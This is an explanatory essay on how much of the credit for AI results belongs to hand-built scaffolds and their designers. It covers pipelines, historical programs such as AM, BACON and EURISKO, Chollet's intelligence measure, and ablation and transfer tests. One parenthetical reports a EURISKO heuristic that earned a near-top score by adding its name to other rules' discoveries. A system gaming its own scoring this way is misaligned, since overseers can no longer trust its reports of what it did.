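# Hand-engineered pipelines and the human contribution to AI achievements

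## What is a scaffold, and how can a designer's thinking end up in it?

A hand-engineered pipeline is software that engineers write around an AI model to help it complete a particular task. The engineers decide how to split the problem into steps, what to give the model at each step, and which of its answers to keep. Such pipelines were used to get well-known AI results in programming contests, olympiad mathematics, abstract puzzles, video games and automated science. If the engineers had to understand the problem quite well before they could write the software, the result is evidence about them as well as about the model, and it is often hard to tell how much each contributed.

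The *model* is the trained network alone, which takes an input and returns an output. The *scaffold* is the software around the model, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and the rules for what happens next. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a very simple example, a calculator app that helps an AI system with arithmetic. Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Some use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that carries out the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap in practice, because the running software keeps rebuilding what the developers assembled.

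### From one call to an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens in a single model call in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts a text prompt into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces more tokens, and the software converts those back into text. The model alone cannot open a file or run a program, and it keeps no memory of the call afterwards.

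A scaffold calls the model in a loop. When the model outputs a request to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead. The scaffold also provides memory by sending the history again with every call. Each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens that one call can handle, so the scaffold has to shorten the history when it grows too long.

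Engineers call a model inside such a loop an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists six jobs for the scaffold: turning raw signals into something the model can use, choosing what enters the prompt, running the loop, executing actions, storing files and records, and checking the work.

None of these jobs requires any knowledge of the task. A loop that runs commands and keeps notes is as useful for repairing a website as for analysing rainfall data. But each job involves choices, and a designer who already knows how to solve the task can make them in a way that leaves the model little to do.

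### A pipeline for word problems

Suppose a team wants software that answers arithmetic word problems such as this one. A school with 9 classrooms buys 14 boxes of pencils. It hands out 50 pencils and has 34 left. How many pencils were in each box?

The team's pipeline makes two calls to a model. The first prompt asks for a list of the quantities, including the unknown one. The second prompt contains that list and asks for an equation relating the quantities. Ordinary code then passes the equation, 14x − 50 = 34, to an algebra solver, which returns x = 6. This is a *bespoke pipeline*, meaning a scaffold whose steps, prompts or selection rules someone designed for one task or one narrow family of tasks. (Current models can answer a problem this easy in one unaided call, but a small example makes the parts easy to see.) The team's understanding of word problems can enter the pipeline in four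 places.

One place a designer's thinking can end up is the *decomposition*, the division of the problem into smaller steps. The team used the plan an algebra teacher gives a class: list the quantities, write an equation, then solve it. They chose it before the first problem arrived, so the model doesn't have to identify algebra as the right approach, and it doesn't solve the equations either. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, recommends chains of prompts because they make "each LLM call an easier task" (an LLM is a large language model). The designer has already handled some of the difficulty by writing the plan.

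In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023) describe a real system similar to the invented one. An early OpenAI model wrote out variables and equations sentence by sentence, and SymPy, an algebra library, solved them. The system got 66.0% of the problems right in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. When the researchers' examples instead reduced each problem to one equation in one step, the same model and solver got 57.5% right.

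Less obviously, a designer's thinking can end up in the *representation* of the problem, or what the model is shown. In the pencil pipeline, the second call receives a list instead of the story. If the list has columns only for the number of groups, the size of each group and the amount taken away, the team has already decided which features of the story matter and has left out the classrooms.

He-Yueya and colleagues also compared their notation, which used equations, with a rival method called PAL, in which the model writes a short Python program and leaves the calculation to the computer. A program has to work forward from what is known, whereas an equation can include an unknown before its value has been found. On 222 problems from algebra textbooks, the model solved 76.3% with equations and 56.2% with programs, although the prompt for equations also included some written advice that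 may account for part of the gap. On the grade-school problems, it did better with programs, solving 73.3% compared with 69.4% with equations. The better notation depends on the problems, so someone has to look at them to choose well.

Most people would look first at the *prompts and hints*. The team might add a list of possible relations to the second prompt (a total, a difference, a rate or a set of equal groups), which turns naming the relation into a multiple-choice question. Designers wrote this sort of knowledge into word-problem software before language models became dominant in the field. Roy and Roth (2017), in *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving*, wrote rules for concepts such as subsets and units of measurement, and their program learned to select the rule that fitted each operation.

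He-Yueya and colleagues raised their model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 69.4% by adding five written principles to the three worked examples they had given it. One principle, that the solution uses all the numbers in the question, shows that hints can include knowledge of the test as well as of the subject. It describes how people write school exercises more than it describes mathematics, and it would be bad advice on the pencil problem, where the 9 classrooms have nothing to do with the answer.

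A hint can also give the model the entire method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed them all without a mistake, using a small, cheap model. Every prompt contained the full strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model only had to return the next move and the resulting position.

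The researchers did this deliberately, to separate executing a plan from having the insight that produces one. They also report that the strategy they supplied is the one language models most often suggest when given none. This weakens the point considerably, because a hint the model could have produced itself takes less away from its achievement than one it could not have.

The fourth place is the *control flow*, the rules for which step runs next, how often to retry and when to stop, together with the *selection rule*, the procedure for choosing which of many candidate answers to submit. The pencil pipeline might run both calls again whenever the solver returns a negative number or a fraction. That check uses the team's common sense that a box holds a whole number of pencils.

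The team might also use *repeated sampling*, which means calling the model many times on the same input. The outputs vary, because chance plays a part in how a model generates text, and the pipeline can submit whichever answer comes up most often. Meyerson and colleagues sampled each Hanoi move until one candidate was three votes ahead of every other. Say the model gives the right move with probability p, and that only one wrong move competes with it. Then a rule that waits for a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

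pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If the model errs once in a thousand moves and there is no voting, its chance of making a million moves without an error is practically zero. If each move must instead win by three votes, and errors are independent, the chance is about 99.9%.

The voting rule uses no knowledge of disks or pencils, so it would work for any task in which answers can match exactly. It helps only when the model already tends to be right. If p is below one half, more votes make the result worse. The whole-pencil check, however, works only for someone who knows what kind of answer to expect. Two pipelines can therefore both "choose the best of many attempts" but depend on their designers' knowledge to very different degrees.

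For the pencil problem, the team decided to use algebra, chose the notation, listed the possible relations and wrote the sanity check. The solver did the algebra. The model only had to turn a few sentences of English into a list and translate "hands out" into a minus sign.

### The same problem with a shell and a notes file

Developers use a *general-purpose scaffold* unchanged across many unrelated tasks, and it contains no strategy for any of them. For example, it might offer only a shell (a program for running typed commands) and a text file for notes. The model receives only the pencil problem. It may answer 6 immediately, or it may first run a line of Python. Any equation it uses comes from the model, and the scaffold won't catch a mistake such as multiplying by the 9 classrooms.

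Evaluators use scaffolds like this to compare models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation group METR ran most models in a basic scaffold with Python, shell commands and a very simple way of handling histories that grew too long. They gave one set of tasks its own simple prompting scaffold, but otherwise wrote nothing specific to any task. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues, has a main leaderboard that accepts any kind of system. Its makers added a second leaderboard that gives every model the same minimal loop and a shell, because they had originally wanted to evaluate language models.

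Generality comes in degrees, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) notes that these two commercial coding agents have much more elaborate prompts than METR's own plain scaffolds, including an instruction to keep to-do lists on long tasks, and that each agent is tuned to its maker's models. Keeping a to-do list is a kind of strategy, but it suits nearly any task. Conversely, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues observe that many scaffolds written for one benchmark are quite general in design.

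A designer's thinking can end up in a scaffold even when the model picks its own steps. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs the process. An agent can still work from a prompt full of hints about the task.

### Who solved the problem?

The objection to crediting AI with pipeline results is that the designers solved the hard part. Recognizing that the pencil story is an equation is the mathematical part of the problem, and the rest is reading and clerical work. A system with the method built in shows that its designers understood the method. The designers would have to add another method before the system could answer a question about probability.

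The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written in advance by a large team, and replies by looking up a conversation that matches what the user has typed so far. The machine would pass as a good conversationalist, but Block wrote that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers."

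Block did not think this was true of every designed machine. He thought that if engineers build in general principles of learning and problem solving, the resulting intelligence is the machine's own, much as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however hard the parents worked on it. The lookup machine is different because somebody on the team had already thought of each clever reply. The pencil pipeline falls in between, because the team thought of the method but had never seen the problem or thought of the answer 6. Block's principle allows for such cases because, under it, a performance misleads to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence.

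The opposing view is that a working system deserves credit for what it does. The algebra solver cannot read English, the team would not answer a million word problems by hand, and only the whole system can turn a word problem into a numerical answer. In the even more striking Hanoi case, leading models that had to write out the full list of moves themselves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and then failed completely on larger puzzles, while a small model in the right scaffold managed 20. Guo and colleagues conclude that performance belongs to the model and scaffold together.

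There may be no neutral way to see the model by itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent, with one step and no outside action, and somebody still has to write the prompt for that step. Also, a pupil who sets up the pencil equation learned how to do it from a teacher, but the pupil still gets the marks.

Both views can be right about the same result, because they matter for different decisions. A school that wants word problems answered needs to know only that the pipeline answers them. Someone who wants to predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar problem learns much less from that success, because the method came from outside the model. The objection is strongest when someone infers from the system's success that the model could do other things like it.

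Experiments can help with that step, within limits. An *ablation* removes one component to see how much the result depended on it. When He-Yueya and colleagues removed the algebra solver and had the model give the value itself, the GSM8K score fell from 69.4% to 22.4%. But the ablated version also had to state the final number directly after the equations, with no room for working, so the drop doesn't measure the solver's contribution alone. The same model reached about 60% without a solver when it reasoned step by step in ordinary prose. An ablation shows how much one particular design depends on a component, but the model might perform very differently without that component in another design.

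A *held-out task* is one that the designers do not see while they build and tune the system, so they cannot fit the software to its answers. It is less effective at stopping them from building in a method for solving that kind of task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong AI models design scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four sets of questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each designer saw 195 labelled questions, 5% of the 3,900 that the finished scaffold then had to answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 on its own. One scaffold scored 0.88, but its code and fixed rules answered almost every question, so the weaker model contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the questions were new to the designer, but they were of kinds it had already studied, and the rules it wrote for those kinds also worked on the new questions.

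## What did earlier critics find when they looked inside celebrated AI programs?

Decades before anyone built a pipeline around a language model, AI researchers argued about whether celebrated programs or their programmers had done the thinking. Programs from the 1970s and 1980s were small enough that a critic could study the code, or at least a thesis describing it, and try to work out which part produced the result. Critics often concluded that a person had made the important decision, for instance by choosing the program's notation or tidying the data before the program ran.

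### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes they will do. Nobody in 1976 knew how to write a program that understands a story, so a researcher who called a loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what the program had to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. Calling a routine SORT misleads nobody, because everyone knows what sorting is and can check that the routine does it.

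One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s that tried to reduce the differences between a starting position and a goal. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a fairer one. He also complained about reports that describe an ambitious program and then mention that only a preliminary version exists, because readers can't distinguish the program's abilities from the author's plans.

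The renaming test is a good check on a description, but it can't show that the code is unintelligent, since a procedure renamed G0034 might still do something impressive. The test also needs adjusting for language models. Many agent scaffolds have parts with names like Planner and Critic, which may be the same model with different prompts. Naming a procedure UNDERSTAND had no effect on what a 1970s Lisp program did, but the word "critic" in a prompt is part of the model's input and can change its output. For these systems, removing the critic and measuring the effect is more useful than renaming it.

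### How AM got from sets to numbers

In the same year, Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program for discovering mathematics, as his doctoral project at Stanford. AM started with concepts such as sets and lists, but no numbers, and arrived at arithmetic, prime numbers and a famous unproved conjecture. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep."

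AM kept a record for each concept, with slots for its definition, its examples, its generalizations and a number for its worth. It also kept an agenda of small tasks, such as finding examples of a particular concept. Each task came with reasons for doing it, from which AM calculated a priority. It took the task at the top of the agenda and ran whichever of its 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, applied. A heuristic might fill in a slot, define a new concept or add more tasks. Other heuristics scored the results by Lenat's criteria for what was interesting, and the scores affected what AM did next.

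Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, explained how this process led to prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic turned the overlap into a new concept. The factors of some numbers form a pair (7 has only 1 and 7), so AM defined the class of such numbers, which are the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM used it to restrict addition to primes, then compared the sums with the even numbers and proposed that every even number is a sum of primes. Goldbach's conjecture is the more precise claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

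AM's step from sets to numbers depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE. Lenat had given AM a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM had loosened it into a test for whether they have the same length. CANONIZE then produced a function that replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became equal. A list of three apples and a list of three pears both became (T T T). Lenat named the collection of such lists "Numbers."

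Haase found that AM used CANONIZE only this once. The code could recognize only a handful of simple relationships between lists, and it couldn't work on the concepts it had produced. In Haase's view, Lenat, rather than AM, connected these strings of Ts with the idea of number by naming them. The name looks like a wishful mnemonic at the project's most celebrated moment. But the lists also behaved like numbers, because AM's other heuristics went on to define addition and multiplication on them, and joining (T T) to (T T T) gives the right answer whatever the lists are called. Haase also defended loose terms such as "concept" as a convenient way to describe what a program is for, provided its builders don't mistake them for the real thing.

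### What the description of AM left out

*AM* (Ritchie and Hanna, 1984) used Lenat's program of the same name as a case study in how AI researchers report their work. Ritchie and Hanna judged the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance." Lenat's thesis described a simple loop that picked tasks and ran separate, readable rules, which he listed in an appendix. When Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out how these rules would run, they found it unclear how AM handled the rules that suggested new tasks, or how a rule could have a condition such as "after trying to" do something else. Lenat had also described some steps as "hacks" without explaining them.

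Lenat conceded much of this. The 243 printed rules corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large, because he had often programmed several cooperating rules together. He maintained that the control loop was as simple as he had reported and that the missing detail was in the rules. He said the hacks contained knowledge about writing Lisp code and nothing specific to mathematics. He agreed with the critics that the field needed better standards of reporting, though he wished they had used somebody else's program as the example.

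Ritchie and Hanna's criticism holds, though it doesn't show that Lenat wrote the discoveries into AM. A large, undescribed piece of code could contain a path to a particular result, and a reader of the thesis had no way to rule that out.

### How much credit belonged to Lisp?

Lenat's own later explanation was more damaging than anything in the case study. Lenat (1983) pointed out in *EURISKO* that AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in the programming language Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was also a set. AM could generalize this definition by replacing the word "Set" with "List" in the code, which produced the definition of a list of lists, another sensible mathematical object.

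This worked so well because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a line or two long in Lisp, so small edits to one of them have a good chance of producing another. Lenat wrote that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked." As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page and the edits stopped producing much of value. He had the same trouble when he tried to make a program edit its own heuristics, which contained large chunks of code. Results improved after he split the heuristics into many small slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

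Lenat also thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) asked more broadly where the meaning of such discoveries resides, and they gave representation a crucial role.

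*Lenat's AM program* (Dietterich, 1987) lists three explanations that Lenat had given over the years for AM's successes and failures. The first credited the heuristics, the second credited the Lisp representation, and the third blamed AM's eventual failure on a lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich suspected that all three were wrong. He hypothesized that AM's operations for making new concepts generated so many interesting ones that even a brute-force search would have found them. As evidence, he cited Weimin Shen, a Carnegie Mellon student whose operators had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by brute force, without editing the code of any starting concept.

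If Dietterich was right, Lisp and AM's heuristics both deserve less credit than Lenat gave them, and whoever chose the operators deserves more. Running AM without its heuristics, or with its concepts in another notation, could have helped to separate these explanations. Dietterich was still calling for such experiments more than ten years after AM appeared.

Lenat did put a number on the human share for AM's successor, EURISKO, which designed a winning fleet for a 1981 tournament of a spaceship battle game. Most entrants had about 20 large ships with huge weapons, whereas EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Lenat went through the program's output about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics that he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He divided the credit for the win about 60/40 in his own favour, and added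 that neither party could have won alone. This was only an estimate, but it's unusual for the builder of a program to offer one at all. (EURISKO's own accounts of credit were less reliable. One of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the discoverers of other rules' valuable conjectures.)

### Kepler's law from two columns of numbers

BACON, a program that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, searched for laws in tables of numbers. Its method is simple enough to follow by hand. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. It adds the result to the table as a new column and repeats this until a column is constant to within a small error.

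Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). Here is the calculation for five planets with modern figures, with P in years and D scaled so that Earth's is 1.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
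| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the first new column is their ratio, D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the next column is the product of D and D/P, which is D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the last column multiplies D²/P by D/P to give D³/P², which is nearly the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

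BACON does the arithmetic, but the two columns of data already contain a good deal of astronomy. Measuring distance from the Sun makes sense only to someone who thinks the planets go around it. An observer on Earth can time how long a planet takes to return to the point opposite the Sun in the sky, which is about 2.14 years for Mars, 1.09 for Jupiter and 1.04 for Saturn, but doesn't see its period directly. With those observed times in the second column, BACON's search would fail because no combination of powers of D and P is constant.

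Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, used BACON as a main example of what they thought was wrong with AI research. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, and he spent years on ideas involving regular solids and musical harmonies. BACON's developers gave the program only the two relevant quantities. The critics said the developers were inadvertently guilty of 20-20 hindsight, because they had removed the part of the problem that took Kepler so long.

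Kepler also had some help, since Copernicus had already put the Sun at the centre and worked out the relative distances. Kepler published an incorrect rule connecting distances to periods in 1596, more than twenty years before he found the right one. If receiving good variables from someone else counts against a discovery, it counts against Kepler's too. BACON's rules were also not specific to planets, and they recovered laws about gases and electricity. The criticism does hold against the claim that BACON repeated Kepler's achievement. BACON showed that a few general rules can find the formula once someone has picked the right quantities.

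### Can a program find an analogy if someone else describes both sides?

Chalmers and colleagues had a similar complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner that finds analogies. SME takes two descriptions written in logical notation. In a standard example, one description contains the statements that the Sun is heavier than a planet and attracts it, and that the planet revolves around the Sun. The other contains statements about a nucleus and an electron. SME matches statements that use the same relation and favours large, connected groups of matches, so it pairs the Sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. If the first description also contains the statement that the attraction causes the orbit, SME can propose that the same is true of the atom.

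The critics argued that whoever wrote the descriptions had done most of the work. People know thousands of things about the Sun, and the author had selected mainly the few that have a counterpart in an atom. The right selection also depends on the comparison. Someone who compares DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that separate, while someone who compares it to a computer program thinks of a sequence of instructions.

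Chalmers and colleagues also rejected the possible defence that a separate module could build the descriptions and pass them to SME. They argued that perception cannot be separated from other cognitive processes, even in principle. As an alternative, they offered Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" Copycat builds its description of the letters while it looks for the analogy, and can revise one to suit the other. Because z has no successor, Copycat might start to read xyz backwards and answer wyz.

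Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in 1998. They defended dividing analogy into stages, such as retrieving a similar case, matching the two descriptions and drawing inferences, and argued that the matching stage works the same way in every domain. They could point to systems in which other software, not a researcher, had produced the descriptions that SME compared. They also criticized Copycat on the same grounds, arguing that it could build its own descriptions only because its authors had given it a tiny world of letters and a hand-made network of ideas such as "successor" and "opposite," and that people would have to do a lot of new work before it could handle analogies about the solar system.

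That reply rebuts the claim that separate stages are impossible in principle. People often reason well from descriptions that others prepared for them, as a student does with an exam question or a doctor with a referral letter. But the reply doesn't justify the solar system example, because the people who chose the statements already knew the analogy. A fairer test would have someone describe the Sun without knowing what SME will compare it to, which is the same precaution as using a held-out task.

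### Brooks on abstraction

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had applied this kind of criticism to nearly the whole of AI. His example in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) was a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging just out of reach. A researcher looked at the scene, ignored the colour of the walls and the style of the chair, and wrote a few statements about a PERSON, a CHAIR and BANANAS, including that a person can stand on a chair. The AI planning program received these statements instead of a photograph, so it only had to search for a sequence of actions. Brooks argued that abstraction, or deciding which features of a situation matter, was the essence of intelligence and the hard part of the problem, and that the researchers were doing it themselves.

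He thought the field kept overlooking this because researchers divided each problem into an AI part, which they solved, and a remainder, such as vision or movement, which they declared not to be AI. His remedy was to build robots that acted in ordinary rooms without a central model of the world. He considered representation "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system, as quoted in Jordanous's 2020 history of the paper.

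The first half of Brooks's argument holds up better today than the second. A developer can now give a photograph directly to a model that accepts images, so supplying a written list of objects instead is a choice, and an evaluator can measure its effect by trying both. But Brooks's robots still depended on their designers' choices, even without a central model. He and his colleagues built them in layers and decided what each layer would do, with one for avoiding obstacles and others for wandering or exploring. A program can also avoid a researcher's simplifications without having a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for AI research. A model with access to a shell works in such an environment, because it lists the actual files rather than reading somebody's summary of them.

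### Does human ingenuity disappear or move?

The critics so far mostly asked who deserved credit. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued that building in human knowledge is also a poor long-term strategy. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective." Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period somewhat longer than a typical project, methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones.

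Sutton's examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had worked hard to encode human knowledge, such as how grandmasters think or how the vocal tract makes sounds, but simpler methods with more computation did better. He wanted programs that can make discoveries as people do, and thought that building in people's past discoveries made it harder to see how discovery works. Much the same happened on a small scale when OpenAI's o3 model made a hand-built strategy for programming contests unnecessary.

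Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched an enormous number of positions, but it evaluated them with an elaborate scoring function that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the end, so it doesn't establish how much human knowledge contributed to a particular result along the way.

Brooks replied to Sutton's post six days later with *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successful methods still needed a great deal of human ingenuity, but in different places. His main example was the convolutional network, a type of neural network that had transformed image recognition. Its designers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn this separately for every position. People also design the rest of the network and collect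 and label the huge sets of images it learns from. Brooks concluded that we should count everything that goes into a solution, including all the human ingenuity and energy.

Later work in image recognition partly supported each of them. Vision transformers, introduced in 2020, dropped most of the built-in assumption about position and still matched the best convolutional networks, as Sutton might have predicted. But they needed very large collections of training images, which people had to assemble. A team can put a lot of knowledge about a test into its training data, for example by generating puzzles that resemble those in the test, and none of that work will be visible in the scaffold.

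Brooks is right that leaving out this work makes a system look more self-sufficient than it is. But if his argument were a reason to deny a system credit, it would apply to every AI system, because somebody chose each one's architecture and training data. How widely the human contribution applies matters more. The assumption built into a convolutional network helps with X-rays, street signs and faces, including ones its designers never saw. The statement that a person can stand on a chair helps with the bananas, but somebody has to write another statement if a ladder replaces the chair.

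## How can one tell whether the solution lies in the scaffold or in the model?

Critics of AM, BACON and the analogy programs had to argue each case from the program's details. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, looked for a definition that would cover all of these cases. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills.

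Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and can probably learn other things. A chess program may owe its skill to its engineers, so its wins don't support the same inference. Chollet imagined an engineer who solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program. Chollet wrote that the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof, because the engineer did the thinking.

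Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. Given enough recordings of a video game, a program could find the recorded situation closest to the current one and copy the response. It would play well but couldn't cope with a different game. Chollet therefore wants evaluators to account for both *priors*, the knowledge a system starts with, and *experience*, the information it gets from practice.

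He also wants them to test *developer-aware generalization*, which means success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. Machine-learning researchers usually check only that the examples are new to the system. The pencil problem was new to the pipeline described earlier, but its designers had seen plenty of similar stories.

### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

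intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

He defines the last three terms using the lengths of computer programs. For example, the shortest program that would do the task well enough might be 1,000 bits long.

- *Skill* is the level of performance the system reaches, weighted by how much the evaluator values the task.
- *Priors* are the share of the program that the system contains before any practice. If someone who has the system needs only 100 more bits to write the program, priors are 0.9.
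- *Experience* is the share that practice supplies. Only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system counts.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share still missing once someone has both the starting system and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. It is zero if that simple program also does well enough in the test.

Suppose a word-problem pipeline starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits, gets 50 from worked examples and must work out the last 50 itself. Its ratio is 50 ÷ 950, or about 0.05. Suppose another system starts with 100 bits, gets 300 from practice and works out the other 600, so its ratio is 600 ÷ 400, or 1.5. If both reach the same skill, the second has almost thirty times the intelligence by this measure.

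Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of those would run forever. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable method can even guarantee an answer within a fixed number of bits of the true length. The result also depends on the programming language. If 1 bit out of 100 is missing, the generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, it is 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, or nearly 1. Gurevich thinks the mathematics is useful mainly as inspiration, and Chollet says that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical.

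Even if calculated perfectly, the formula also can't separate what a trained model learned about algebra from what the team put in its prompts. Both count as priors because both are part of the starting system. An evaluator who wants to know the scaffold's share needs rougher tests, and Chollet's ideas suggest five.

### Does it work on tasks its designers never saw?

The most direct test is *transfer*: running the unchanged system on held-out tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that the more general the claim about a system, the more these tasks should differ from the ones used to develop it. New questions of the same kind are enough for a system that is only supposed to answer grade-school mathematics questions. A flight-booking agent should also be tested on a redesigned website. An agent that is supposed to handle the web in general needs entirely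 new tasks, and one claimed to be fully general needs new domains. Only 5 of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined had a suitable set of held-out tasks or planned to add one.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of STeP, an agent that led the leaderboard of the WebArena benchmark in 2024. It solved 35.8% of the benchmark's 812 tasks, which are set on copies of real websites, and more than doubled the best score of WebArena's own baseline agents. But STeP's developers had written policies for the specific tasks in WebArena. To reach a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for instance, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this made sense for the developers' purpose, which was to combine policies for tasks known in advance. They expect STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, but they didn't test this.

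The pencil pipeline would probably handle new stories about buses or biscuits, but not a probability question. With a general-purpose scaffold, the same model could at least try both.

### What changes when a part is removed or the model is swapped?

A *removal* test ablates the task-specific parts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran one on ShinkaEvolve, a pipeline in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its results. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. It reached the pipeline's best previously reported result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

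Three runs each is a very small sample, but Gideoni and colleagues found a clearer effect when they changed the problem's formulation. For one mathematical inequality, every search method they tried lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions, all the methods reached 0.3482, including one that simply asked a model for many programs and kept the best. This human reformulation improved the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had.

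What the model sees can matter just as much. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares agents that search a simulated company's full records with the same agents in a smaller environment built around the task. Agents that found the relevant evidence did about equally well in both, passing 84.2% of checks with the full records and 82.7% in the smaller environment. But agents failed 175 checks in the full records because they never reached the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environment, whose makers had already done some of the searching.

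For the pencil pipeline, an evaluator could remove the plan, the list of relations and the whole-pencil check, and let the model reason in ordinary prose. If the model still answers 6, the plan was unnecessary. If it gets stuck, the plan supplied something the model couldn't produce unaided, at least in that setting.

*Replacement* instead keeps the scaffold and changes the model. If a much weaker model does as well, the scaffold is probably doing the hard part, as with the rule-based scaffold that answered nearly every question for GPT-5.4-mini. In the pencil pipeline, a small model might do as well as a large one because each step is easy. If a stronger model scores much higher in the same scaffold, the model must be contributing something the scaffold doesn't.

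Rodionov (2026) varied both the model and the scaffold in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The first agent used a general scaffold that was also used for mazes and command-line work. A second version changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report difficulties. A third version added a script that restarted lost games, and the fourth agent used a scaffold written for ARC-AGI-3. The scores below, out of 100, reflect how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it needed.

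| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | With reporting instruction | With reporting and scripted restarts | Written for the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
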